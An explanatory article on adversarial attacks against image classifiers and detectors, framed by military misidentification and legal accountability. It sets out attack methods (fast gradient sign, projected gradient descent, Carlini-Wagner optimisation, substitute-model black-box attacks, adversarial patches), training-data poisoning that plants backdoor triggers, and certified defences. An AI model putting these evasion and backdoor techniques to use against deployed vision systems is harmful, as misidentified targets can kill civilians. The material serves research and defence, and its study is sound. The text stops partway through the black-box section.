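# Adversarial attacks on image classifiers and accountability for the misidentifications they cause

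## How an image classifier decides, and what it means to attack one

An adversarial attack on a computer-vision system is a deliberate change to an image, or to an object in front of a camera, that makes the system misidentify or miss the object. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. People often notice nothing odd about it and still recognise what it shows. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace such attacks back to 1988. Interest grew sharply after 2013, when two research groups independently found an effective way to compute adversarial examples for neural networks. In IEEE Spectrum in 2020, the philosopher David Danks cited a turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle.

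Armed forces already use this kind of software. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an essay for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a NATO-affiliated body in Germany, Alhajjar (2022) notes that computer vision has helped to find people and objects of interest in Iraq and Syria. He imagines an autonomous weapon that mistakes friendly vehicles for enemy ones, and an enemy fighter jet that is misidentified as a bird. Both examples are hypothetical. If such an error kills someone, though, who is accountable depends partly on technical facts, such as how much the attacker had to know about the model and whether anyone could have foreseen the attack.

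### From pixels to a label

A computer receives a photograph as a grid of numbers. The Stanford CS231n lecture *Image Classification* (2025) gives the example of a colour picture of 800 by 600 pixels. Each pixel has three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, which makes 1,440,000 numbers in all. Nothing in the grid marks where a cat ends and the sofa behind it begins. If the camera moves slightly, all the pixels change although the cat is the same. Nobody has managed to write a rule by hand that copes with this, so developers train a model on labelled pictures instead.

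A classifier is a model that gives a whole image one label from a fixed list. The simplest kind multiplies every pixel value by a number called a weight and adds up the results, using a separate set of weights for each label. Stanford CS231n gives the example of a four-pixel image with values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, plus a constant of 1.1, which gives a total of −96.8. The total for "dog" is 437.9. These totals are the scores, and the classifier chooses the label with the highest score. A neural network stacks many layers of such sums with a simple non-linear step between them, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, so that later layers combine patterns from earlier ones. The last layer still produces one score per label.

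Take a photograph of a bus and a network with three possible labels: bus, truck and tank. Suppose the pixels go in and the scores 2, 1 and 0 come out. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

p(label) = e^(score of that label) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all labels

With e at about 2.718, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by that sum gives about 67 percent for bus, 24 percent for truck and 9 percent for tank, so the network labels the image "bus".

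The percentages add up to 100 whatever the picture shows. Given a photograph of a cow, the same network still divides the total among bus, truck and tank, and may assign most of it to one of them. A picture unlike the training data, which researchers call an out-of-distribution input, can therefore get a confident wrong label without any attack. The 67 percent is a rescaled score and does not mean that two in three such pictures are buses. Developers have to check on test images how closely the score matches how often the network is right.

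An adversary needs to change the pixels so that a wrong label gets the highest score. If the change lowers the bus score from 2 to 1.4 and raises the truck score from 1 to 1.6, the percentages become 41 for bus, 49 for truck and 10 for the third class, and the label changes to "truck".

### Loss and gradient

To find such a change efficiently, the adversary borrows the machinery of training. Training needs a measure of how wrong the model is on a given picture, and this measure is the loss. The usual one for classifiers is

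L = −ln p(correct label)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The loss is zero when the correct label gets 100 percent and grows without limit as its share falls towards nothing. For the bus above it is 0.41, and after the flip to "truck" it is 0.90. In Stanford CS231n's own three-class example the correct label gets only 13 percent, for a loss of 2.04. A fresh network with ten labels scores them all about equally and starts near 2.3. Training consists of adjusting the weights, over and over, so that the average loss across the training pictures goes down.

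The gradient tells the developer which way to adjust. It is a list of slopes, one for each number that could change. For an image with d pixel values the gradient of the loss is

∇L = (∂L/∂x₁, ∂L/∂x₂, …, ∂L/∂x_d)

and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises or falls when one value goes up slightly and the rest stay put. In the four-pixel example the slopes of the scores are simply the weights: raising the fourth pixel by one raises the cat score by 2.0 and leaves the dog score alone, because the dog weight for that pixel is zero. In a deep network the slopes are harder to read off, and an algorithm called backpropagation computes them layer by layer from the output back to the input.

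A developer trains a classifier by computing the slopes of the loss with respect to the weights and adjusting the weights to lower the loss. An adversary uses nearly the same calculation and software, but holds the weights fixed, computes the slopes with respect to the pixels and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. Vassilev and colleagues point out that this method suits images well because pixel values can vary almost smoothly, whereas a word in a sentence cannot be changed by a small fraction.

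### Classifiers and detectors

Image classification assumes one main object per picture, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains, but a street or a battlefield contains many. A detector is a model that finds the objects in a scene, draws a box around each and labels it. *Do You See What I See?* (2022), a study of automated content analysis, explains that a detection algorithm generally proposes regions that might contain something, classifies each region, then keeps only the best-fitting of any overlapping boxes. Amazon's content-moderation service uses a detector that labels objects such as weapons and drugs, each with a confidence score.

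Classifiers and detectors can make different kinds of errors. A classifier has to return some label, but a detector can return nothing for an object in plain view, because developers set a minimum confidence and drop every bounding box below it. Engineers call a missed target a false negative and a reported target that is not there a false positive. Detectors are also harder to deceive. Vassilev and colleagues explain that the adversary has to defeat the classification in many boxes of different sizes at once, so a result against a classifier is weak evidence of how a detector would perform on the same scene.

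### What the adversary wants, knows and can change

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask every researcher who proposes a defence to state a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, they argue, the claim that a model is robust is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an adversary with no limits could replace the whole picture. They recommend assuming an adversary even where nobody is hostile, because deliberately searching for failures is a much more severe test than random sampling. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1 percent chance of revealing the failure.

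Attacks differ first in their aim. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses C(x) for the label that the classifier gives to image x, and y for the true label. An untargeted attack succeeds if the altered image x_adv gets any wrong label, C(x_adv) ≠ y, so either "truck" or "tank" is enough for the bus. A targeted attack succeeds only if C(x_adv) = y*, a label the adversary chose. This is usually harder, and an adversary who wants "tank" has to close a score gap of 2 instead of 1. An attack on a detector can also aim to hide an object, and it succeeds when no box appears. Someone protecting a real tank wants it to vanish or to pass for something harmless, while someone who wants the enemy to waste a missile wants "tank" to appear where there is none.

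Attacks range from white-box to black-box, depending on how much the adversary knows about the system. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attack as one in which the adversary has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the adversary has little or no knowledge of the system and can at most submit images and observe the outputs. Some systems return scores and others only a label, but recent methods usually succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. An adversary may also train a substitute model, compute adversarial examples on it, and count on them to fool the real target too, an effect researchers call transfer. Gray-box attacks fall in between, such as when the adversary knows the architecture but not the weights.

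Researchers assume white-box access because they want to test the worst case, although an enemy in the field is unlikely to have a copy of the other side's targeting software. Carlini and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography under which designers assume that the opponent knows how the system works and keep secret only something small and replaceable, such as a key. A defence that holds against a fully informed adversary also holds against an ignorant one, but the reverse does not follow. Because white-box tests assume so much knowledge, their success rates are a poor estimate of what a real opponent would achieve.

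An adversary's means of attack differ most between the laboratory and the field. Many researchers assume, often without saying so, that the adversary can edit pixel values directly. That is realistic for a picture uploaded to a website. An adversary facing a camera on a vehicle or a drone can only change physical objects, for instance with paint or an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that causes a model to err wherever it appears in the scene. The pattern has to keep working as the distance, angle and light change. Danks argued that armed forces should expect opponents to make this effort, because armed forces deploy AI where opponents have time to prepare and the most control over the surroundings. He based this argument on incentives and cited no field cases.

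Real attackers may not use gradients at all. Vassilev and colleagues report a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fraudulent copies of genuine websites. The researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring.

### Measuring the change

When the adversary can edit pixels, researchers cap the size of the edit. This cap, called the perturbation budget and written ε, limits the distance between the original picture and the altered one. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

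If an adversary changes the values of a two-pixel grey image from 100 and 150 to 103 and 146, the changes are 3 and −4. The L-infinity distance is the size of the larger change, which is 4. The L2 distance is √(9 + 16) = 5. The edit is within a budget of ε = 4 under L-infinity but exceeds it under L2.

The two measures differ much more on a full-size picture. If an adversary shifts each of the 1,440,000 values in an 800-by-600 photograph by 4, which is barely visible, the L-infinity distance is 4 and the L2 distance is 4,800. A 16-by-12-pixel sticker that shifts each value it covers by 200 has the same L2 distance but an L-infinity distance of 200. A defence designed for small L-infinity changes offers no assurance against the sticker, even though the sticker covers only one pixel in 2,500.

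Carlini and colleagues concede that budgets of this type are "highly limited" and do not match real threats closely, but defend them as precise enough to test. They also argue that a model which fails under a small budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. This last claim is an unproven judgement. An edit that works on a stored file may do nothing once the pattern is printed and photographed outdoors in varying weather.

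### Tampering with training

An adversary can also interfere earlier, by corrupting the training process. This is called poisoning, and the simplest way to do it is to add or alter training images or their labels. Poisoning can create a backdoor, which means that the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in the image, and then gives the label that the adversary planted. Vassilev and colleagues describe the first demonstration, from 2017, in which researchers put a small patch on some training images and changed the labels of those images to a target class. The trained classifier then gave that label to any image with the patch. The adversary needs access during training to plant the association and again later to show the trigger, so outsourced training and third-party data are natural opportunities for the first step.

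*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of models that control machines, concludes that the success rates of targeted backdoors and of patches that merely degrade performance measure different risks, so they cannot be ranked against each other. The same caution applies to comparing white-box results with black-box ones.

### Two meanings of "attack"

In machine learning, an attack is an act of deception or tampering directed at a model, such as a graduate student altering a file on a laptop. In the law of armed conflict, Article 49(1) of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence. "Adversary" in the treaty means the opposing party to the conflict, while in computer science it means whoever makes the deceptive input.

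Military writing on adversarial attacks easily confuses the technical and legal senses of "attack". Alhajjar uses the word for manipulated inputs in an essay that also discusses lethal weapons. The difference matters legally because the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target falls on those who plan or decide upon an attack in the treaty's sense. A soldier who paints a deceptive pattern on a roof has mounted an adversarial attack, though painting is not an act of violence. An officer who fires on a mislabelled bus has carried out an attack in law without manipulating the image. If the soldier painted the pattern to draw that fire, calling it an adversarial attack doesn't settle whether he shares in the violence.

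### Four forms of accountability

Suppose a pattern on the roof of a bus leads a drone's detector to label the bus a tank, an operator fires, and passengers die. Asking who is responsible then involves several questions, which are raised in different forums and under different rules.

| Form | Who answers | To whom | What a claimant or prosecutor has to show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
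| State responsibility | A state | Other states, in the main | Conduct attributable to the state that breached an international obligation | An end to the breach, and reparation |
| Individual criminal responsibility | A person, such as an operator or commander | A national or international criminal court | A prohibited act and, as a rule, a guilty state of mind | Punishment |
| Civil liability | A maker, a user or the deceiver | The injured person, before a civil court | Harm, its cause, and usually fault or a defective product | Compensation |
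| Discipline or institutional correction | A member of an organisation, or the organisation itself | Superiors, inspectors or a regulator | A broken rule, or just a procedure that failed | Reprimand, dismissal, new procedures, withdrawal of the software |

The answers can differ on the same facts. A criminal court may acquit an operator who honestly believed the label on the screen, while the state that deployed the drone may still owe reparation. The manufacturer may owe the families compensation for a defect that no engineer intended, or may avoid liability because a domestic rule shields military contractors from suit. An air force may find that nobody broke an order and still withdraw the detector.

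## Mathematical results on why small changes work and what can be proved

An image contains so many numbers that changes too small to notice in any one of them can add up to a large change in a classifier's score. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Earlier researchers had attributed adversarial examples to overfitting or the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Later researchers have accepted the arithmetic but disputed whether it fully explains adversarial examples.

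### Many small changes add up

Researchers usually rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale become 8/255, or about 0.031. If an adversary may move every value by at most ε, the most damaging choice against a linear classifier is to raise the values with positive weights and lower those with negative weights. All the changes then push the score the same way, and the total shift is

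shift = ε × m × n

where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each weight has size 0.001 and each value moves by 8/255 in the worst direction, the score shifts by about 4.7, which is more than the bus's lead of 1 over the truck in the earlier example. If the direction of each change is random, most of the changes cancel out and the typical shift is ε × m × √n, or about 0.012, where ε is the size of each change, m is the size of each weight and n is the number of values. The adversary's change therefore shifts the score about 388 times as much as random noise of the same size, which is why a classifier can label a grainy picture correctly and still mislabel one that looks untouched.

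Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6 percent to 99 percent when they moved each pixel value by 0.25 in the worst direction. That is a large change, but people can still read the digits because they are almost pure black and white. Training a neural network on digits with random noise added did not help much. It still misclassified 86 to 90 percent of adversarial examples, about as many as a network trained without noise.

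Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that engineers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. They took the success of the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that needs little computation, as evidence that deep networks are linear enough for the argument to apply.

The argument doesn't explain why training produces slopes that have so little to do with what people see. Its sum is also reliable only close to the starting image, because the slopes of a deep network change from one image to the next. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a large enough network can in principle represent a function that resists these attacks, though ordinary training does not favour one. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) recounts a 2016 objection by Tanay and Griffin, who argued that linearity is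 not a sufficient explanation, and that the boundary between two labels tilts so that it passes close to the training images, along directions in which those images hardly vary.

### Predictive patterns that people do not see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues looked in the data for the reason small changes work. Training rewards any pattern that helps to predict the label, whether or not people can perceive it. Pictures of buses might share a faint texture that predicts "bus" as well as the wheels do, and an adversary could change the texture without touching the wheels.

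Their definitions use two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, adjusted so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, and robustly useful if the average is still positive after an adversary has made the worst permitted change to each image. A useful, non-robust feature helps predict the label on ordinary images, but the adversary can make it indicate the opposite label.

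To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier and chose a new target label for every training image. They altered each image slightly until the classifier gave it the target label, then recorded that label as correct. To a person, the resulting images look mislabelled, so that a picture of a cat might carry the label "deer". They then trained a new classifier only on these images and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels. The table gives its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on a reduced version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection.

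| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new labels assigned by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10 percent on CIFAR-10. The bottom row is the strongest evidence, because under a fixed rule the visible content always matches the wrong label. If every cat is labelled "deer" and every deer "dog", a classifier that learned from visible shapes would call a real deer a dog. A classifier can label the deer correctly only if it learned from the tiny alterations.

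The same account could explain why adversarial examples made for one model can fool another, since separately trained models may learn the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. Adversarial examples from the original model most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images.

The journal Distill published six comments on the paper in August 2019. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, report that the commenters reproduced many of the experiments, with no failed attempts. Two of those who succeeded, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first. Another commenter, Eric Wallace, found that a model can also learn to classify real images from another model's mistakes, so the effect is not limited to adversarial examples.

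*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested whether the alterations might contain faint traces of ordinary visible features. A simple model that used only provably robust features reached 23.5 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on the randomly relabelled images. Goh compared this with a total of 88 percent, although Ilyas and colleagues give 63.3 percent for that dataset. With either total, visible features explain part of the random-label result. When the images were relabelled by the fixed rule, the same model scored 6.8 percent, which is worse than guessing, so the fixed-rule result is better supported.

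Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. He searched for changes that fooled one network while ten others still gave the right answer. Under an L-infinity budget of 8/255, his examples fooled the target network 98.6 percent of the time and a newly trained network 0.8 percent of the time. For a standard attack, the figures were 99.6 and 52.1 percent. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with his examples, the new classifier scored 2.5 percent on real images.

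He also built a task with no fragile features, telling all-black images from all-white ones, and made one training label in ten wrong. A classifier can solve this task while tolerating changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, but a network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels was fooled by changes of 0.01. Ilyas and colleagues accepted both results but replied that they had never claimed predictive features were the only cause of adversarial examples. They had argued that fixing bugs will not eliminate such examples.

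In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned how useful the hidden, non-robust features are. They trained models on these features in four ways, three of which use no labels and rely instead on tasks such as filling in masked parts of an image. On CIFAR-10, the least successful of the four methods kept 31 percent of the accuracy it reached with ordinary images. The corresponding figure for robust features was 79 percent. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work mainly for training with labels. An adversary can exploit a shortcut just as well, so this conclusion gives little reassurance to anyone who deploys a classifier trained with labels.

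Theorists still disagree about why small changes fool classifiers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes the weakness to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap and interfere. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* instead attributes it to the set of images that a network assigns to a concept, which extends in too many directions, and proposes reducing the number of directions. The same paper cites a 2019 finding that adversarial examples also exist among realistic images, contrary to some theorists' suggestion that networks fail only on images unlike any real one.

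### Whether accuracy and robustness conflict

Training a model on adversarial examples, called adversarial training, often makes it less accurate on ordinary images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved that this loss is unavoidable for some data.

Their proof uses artificial data with labels +1 and −1. One strong feature equals the label 95 percent of the time, and small changes cannot reverse it. There are also many faint features, each a random number with a spread of 1 and an average slightly on the side of the correct label. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, and each average is 0.03 towards the correct label. One faint feature alone barely helps predict the label, but the mean of all 10,000 has a spread of only 0.01 and falls on the correct side about 99.9 percent of the time. If an adversary moves each faint feature by 0.06 towards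 the wrong label, the mean falls on the wrong side just as often.

The theorem covers every possible classifier for such data. If the strong feature is right with probability p and the classifier has an accuracy of 1 − δ on unaltered data, its accuracy under attack is at most

δ × p ÷ (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99 percent accurate gets at most 19 percent under attack. The strong feature is wrong in 5 percent of cases, and a classifier with a total error of 1 percent can fail in at most a fifth of those, so it must follow the faint features at least four-fifths of the time when the two disagree. The adversary makes them disagree in the other 95 percent of cases, where following the faint features gives the wrong answer. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95 percent with or without an attack.

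*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that this adversary does not produce proper adversarial examples. Moving all the faint features changes which label the evidence supports, so the original label may no longer be correct.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) posed a more direct challenge by measuring how far apart the classes lie in real image collections. In CIFAR-10, the two closest training images with different labels are 0.212 apart in L-infinity distance, while experimenters usually allow changes of up to 0.031. In SVHN, a set of house-number images, the distance is 0.094 after excluding three duplicate or very noisy images, and the usual limit is also 0.031.

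Yang and colleagues then proved that a classifier can be both robust and accurate when the gaps between classes are wide. Suppose every pair of classes is at least 2r apart, and the classifier picks the class with the member closest to the image. An unaltered image is at distance zero from its own class. After a change smaller than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the label stays the same.

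This proof does not tell a developer how to train such a model. Building its classifier would require every possible image of each class, and the measurements cover only a few well-curated collections. Aerial pictures of similar vehicles could lie much closer together. Yang and colleagues found that existing robust training methods did far better on training images than on new ones, and they attribute the loss of accuracy to those methods. Their argument is persuasive for the benchmarks they measured, but a developer who uses current methods still has to expect a loss.

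### A guarantee from random noise

If an attack on a model fails, a better attack may still succeed. Certified robustness is a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the model's answer for a given image. *LiST* (2026) notes that accuracy in attack tests is an upper bound on a model's real robustness and certified accuracy is a lower bound.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved a guarantee that works for any classifier. Randomised smoothing runs the original classifier on many copies of the image, each with random noise from a bell curve of spread σ added to every pixel value. The smoothed classifier returns the most common label.

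Suppose the original classifier labels a noisy copy of the image "bus" with probability p, and count every other label as "not bus". The noisy copies form a cloud centred on the image. An adversary's change δ moves the cloud by its L2 size, ‖δ‖, without changing the cloud's shape. If ‖δ‖ is small compared with σ, the standard deviation of the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the probability of "bus" cannot fall far below p.

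To find the lowest possible share, Cohen and colleagues considered every classifier that labels at least a share p of the old cloud "bus". By an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the one that does worst on the new cloud has a flat boundary at right angles to the adversary's change. This boundary lies at a distance of σ Φ⁻¹(p) from the original image. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. After the change, the share of "bus" answers is still at least

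Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖ ÷ σ)

This share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

which is the certified radius. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58. A change of L2 size 0.3 leaves at least 87 percent of the noisy copies labelled "bus", and at 0.58 the guaranteed share falls to one half. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still uses their formula.

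Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the software estimates it by sampling. In the 2019 experiments, it used 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label and another 100,000 to calculate a conservative lower limit for p. The procedure had at most a 0.1 percent chance of issuing a false certificate and took 110 seconds for each ImageNet picture. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the largest radius the procedure can certify with σ = 0.25 is about 0.95.

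More noise allows a larger certified radius but hides more of the image. The 2019 results on ImageNet show this tradeoff in certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model labels correctly and certifies at the stated radius.

| L2 radius | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
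| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

### Certified accuracy since 2019

These figures are out of date, and many researchers have since added a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes the procedure, which adds random noise to an image, removes it with the diffusion model, and passes the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier. Developers can then use a strong existing classifier without training it on noisy pictures. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses a classifier that labels 88.6 percent of ordinary ImageNet validation pictures correctly, and tests certification on 250 pictures. At larger radii the diffusion model can estimate the noise wrongly and produce images that the classifier mislabels. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to handle these errors, which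 raises certified accuracy on handwritten digits at radius 1.25 from 89.8 to 92.0 percent.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with certification nearly ten times as fast.

Another approach avoids sampling by limiting how fast a network's scores can change. This limit is called a Lipschitz constant, L. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, sets out the general theorem. If no score can change by more than L per unit of L2 distance, the top label's lead over the runner-up can shrink by at most 2L per unit. A lead of m therefore guarantees the label within a radius of m ÷ (2L). With L = 1, the bus's lead of 1 over the truck gives a radius of 0.5.

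In 2019 Cohen and colleagues judged such limits too loose for large networks. *LipNeXt* (2026) applies them to networks with billions of weights and reports gains of 8 percent at radius 1 and 3 percent at radius 36/255 (about 0.14) over earlier ImageNet results.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate guarantees that the label will not change within the radius, but the label may still be wrong. A smoothed classifier that mistakes a bus for a tank can certify "tank" with a large radius. Each certificate also applies to only one image, so a certified accuracy of 49 percent does not guarantee that the next picture a drone takes is protected. An adversary may be able to make the system abstain, without breaking the guarantee, by bringing the classifier's votes on the noisy copies close to an even split. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) warns against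 treating certification as security.

The radii are also small. A change of 8/255 to every value of a 224 by 224 image has an L2 size of about 12, roughly 21 times the radius of 0.58 in the example above. A change of size 0.58 spread evenly over the whole image moves each value by less than half a step on the 0-to-255 scale. Moving the camera slightly usually changes the image by more than that, so most certificates do not cover changes of viewpoint either.

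An adversarial patch lies even further outside the certified radius of 0.58. Changing a single colour value from 0 to 1 has an L2 size of 1, which exceeds that radius. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers about 5 percent of the image and contains 7,500 values. If it changes each value by half the full range, its L2 size is about 43, or 74 times the certified radius. On the same assumption, even a sticker of 5 by 5 pixels has a size of about 4.3. The certificate therefore cannot establish whether either patch would succeed. A useful guarantee against patches would hold for any pattern within a limited area, which is how certified patch defences define the threat.

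## Laboratory experiments on attacks against digital images

Most later attacks on digital images build on the methods that the two research groups published in 2013. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) cites earlier research on spam filters, which spammers evade by disguising suspicious words or adding innocent ones.

### The 2013 experiments

Earlier evasion methods handled only linear and similarly simple classifiers. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) sought a method for any classifier whose gradient an adversary can compute. They trained a linear classifier on 100 handwritten digits to tell 3s from 7s, then changed a correctly labelled 3 in small steps along the gradient. They limited the total change to 5,000 grey levels over 784 pixels, an average of about 6 per pixel. The classifier labelled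 the result a 7, although the picture looked only faintly like one.

Biggio and colleagues mainly tested attacks using malicious PDF files. The adversary could add keywords to a file but not remove any, since removal might corrupt it. A linear classifier missed nearly all the malicious files after 5 to 10 keywords were added. Neural networks resisted better at first because their slopes were close to zero in many places, which stalled the search for effective changes. The search succeeded more often once it also favored changes that made the files resemble harmless ones. An adversary who had no access to the model but could train a copy on 100 sample files did almost as well as one with full knowledge.

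In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues distorted a range of photographs slightly so that AlexNet, a leading deep network for classifying images at the time, labelled them "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. They report finding an adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network they studied.

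Random noise reduced accuracy far less than adversarial changes did. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, yet a network still labelled 51 percent correctly. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

The other surprise was that adversarial examples made for one network also fooled another trained on different images, though the effect was weak at the smallest distortions. One would expect the smallest damaging change to depend on the accidents of a single training run. The researchers split 60,000 digits into halves and trained a network on each. Adversarial examples for the first network gave the second an error rate of 5.9 percent, against 2.4 percent for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the distortion from about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43 percent, while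 noise of that size produced 2.7 percent.

### One step or many

Szegedy and colleagues had to solve a slow optimisation problem for each image. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues published a year later, needs a single gradient:

x_adv = x + ε × sign(∇L)

The sign function replaces each positive slope with +1 and each negative slope with −1, so every pixel value moves by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss is nearly linear around the image, no other change within the L-infinity budget raises it more. For a targeted attack, the adversary computes the loss as if the chosen label were correct and subtracts the step.

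The method changed the GoogLeNet network's label for a photograph using ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an image file can store. On CIFAR-10, with a much larger ε of 0.1, a network mislabelled 87 percent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 96.6 percent in its wrong answers. A deployer who discarded low-confidence labels would therefore have kept most of these errors.

One long step can miss, because the slopes change along the way. Projected gradient descent takes several shorter steps of size η and recomputes the gradient before each one:

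x_next = Π(x_current + η × sign(∇L))

The projection Π moves any value more than ε from the original back to the nearest permitted value. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues credit this form to a 2017 paper by Madry and colleagues, though Biggio and colleagues had already used a loop of steps and projections in 2013.

Take again the two-pixel grey image with values 100 and 150, and a budget of ε = 4. Let u and v be the changes to the first and second pixel, and suppose the lead of "bus" over "truck" is

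lead = 1.6 − 0.5u + 0.2v − 0.1uv

At the original image, the slope of the lead is −0.5 for the first pixel and +0.2 for the second. Lowering the lead raises the loss, so the adversary should raise the first pixel and lower the second. A single step of 4 changes the pixels to 104 and 146 and the lead to 0.4, so the label is still "bus".

If the adversary takes steps of 3, the first step gives pixel values of 103 and 147. The slopes there are −0.2 and −0.1, so the adversary raises both pixels, and the second step gives 106 and 150. The first pixel is now 6 away from its original value, which exceeds the budget, so the projection moves it back to 104.

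| Position | First pixel | Second pixel | Lead of "bus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 100 | 150 | 1.6 |
| After one step of 4 | 104 | 146 | 0.4 |
| After one step of 3 | 103 | 147 | 0.4 |
| After a second step of 3 | 106 | 150 | −1.4 |
| After the projection | 104 | 150 | −0.4 |

The lead is now negative, so the classifier labels the image "truck". The single step failed within the same budget because it used the second pixel's slope at the starting point, and that slope had changed sign by the time the first pixel had risen by 3.

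### The smallest change that works

Both methods fix a budget and test whether it is enough. Szegedy and colleagues had looked for the smallest change r that gives an image x the chosen label y*:

minimise ‖r‖₂ so that C(x + r) = y* and every pixel value stays between 0 and 1

A label flips abruptly and has no useful slope. They therefore dropped the condition on the label and added a penalty for missing it:

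minimise c × ‖r‖ + L(x + r, y*)

Here L is the loss with y* treated as the correct label, and c is the weight given to the size of the change. They tried different values of c until they found a small change that made the classifier output y*.

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner refined this search in 2017. Their version for L2 distance works on the scores directly:

minimise ‖r‖₂² + c × max(highest other score − score of y*, −κ)

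In this version, c is the weight on reaching the label. The second term falls as the score for y* rises relative to the highest score among the other labels, and stops falling once y* leads by κ. After that, only a smaller change to the image can reduce the total. With κ = 0, the search ends just across the boundary between two labels, while a larger κ requires a more confident misclassification.

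In the two-pixel example, the smallest L2 change that removes the bus's lead is about 3.13, if pixel values need not be whole numbers. It raises the first pixel by about 3.07 and the second by 0.6. Changing only the first pixel would take 3.2. For a real network, nobody can be sure that the search has found the smallest change, so the distance it returns is an upper limit on the true minimum, and the classifier may be more fragile than the result suggests.

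### Working without the model

All these methods need the target model's gradients, which companies and armies keep secret. An outsider can instead compute the gradients of a substitute model, or estimate the target's by querying it. RAND, a US research organisation, has tested how much knowing the target's gradients helps in attacks on military target recognition.

The adversary can build a substitute by sending pictures to the target, recording the labels it returns and training a new model on them. Ilyas and colleagues report that Papernot and colleagues used this approach against commercial services from Google, Amazon and MetaMind. Customers trained the Google service on their own data, and the attack on it was untargeted.

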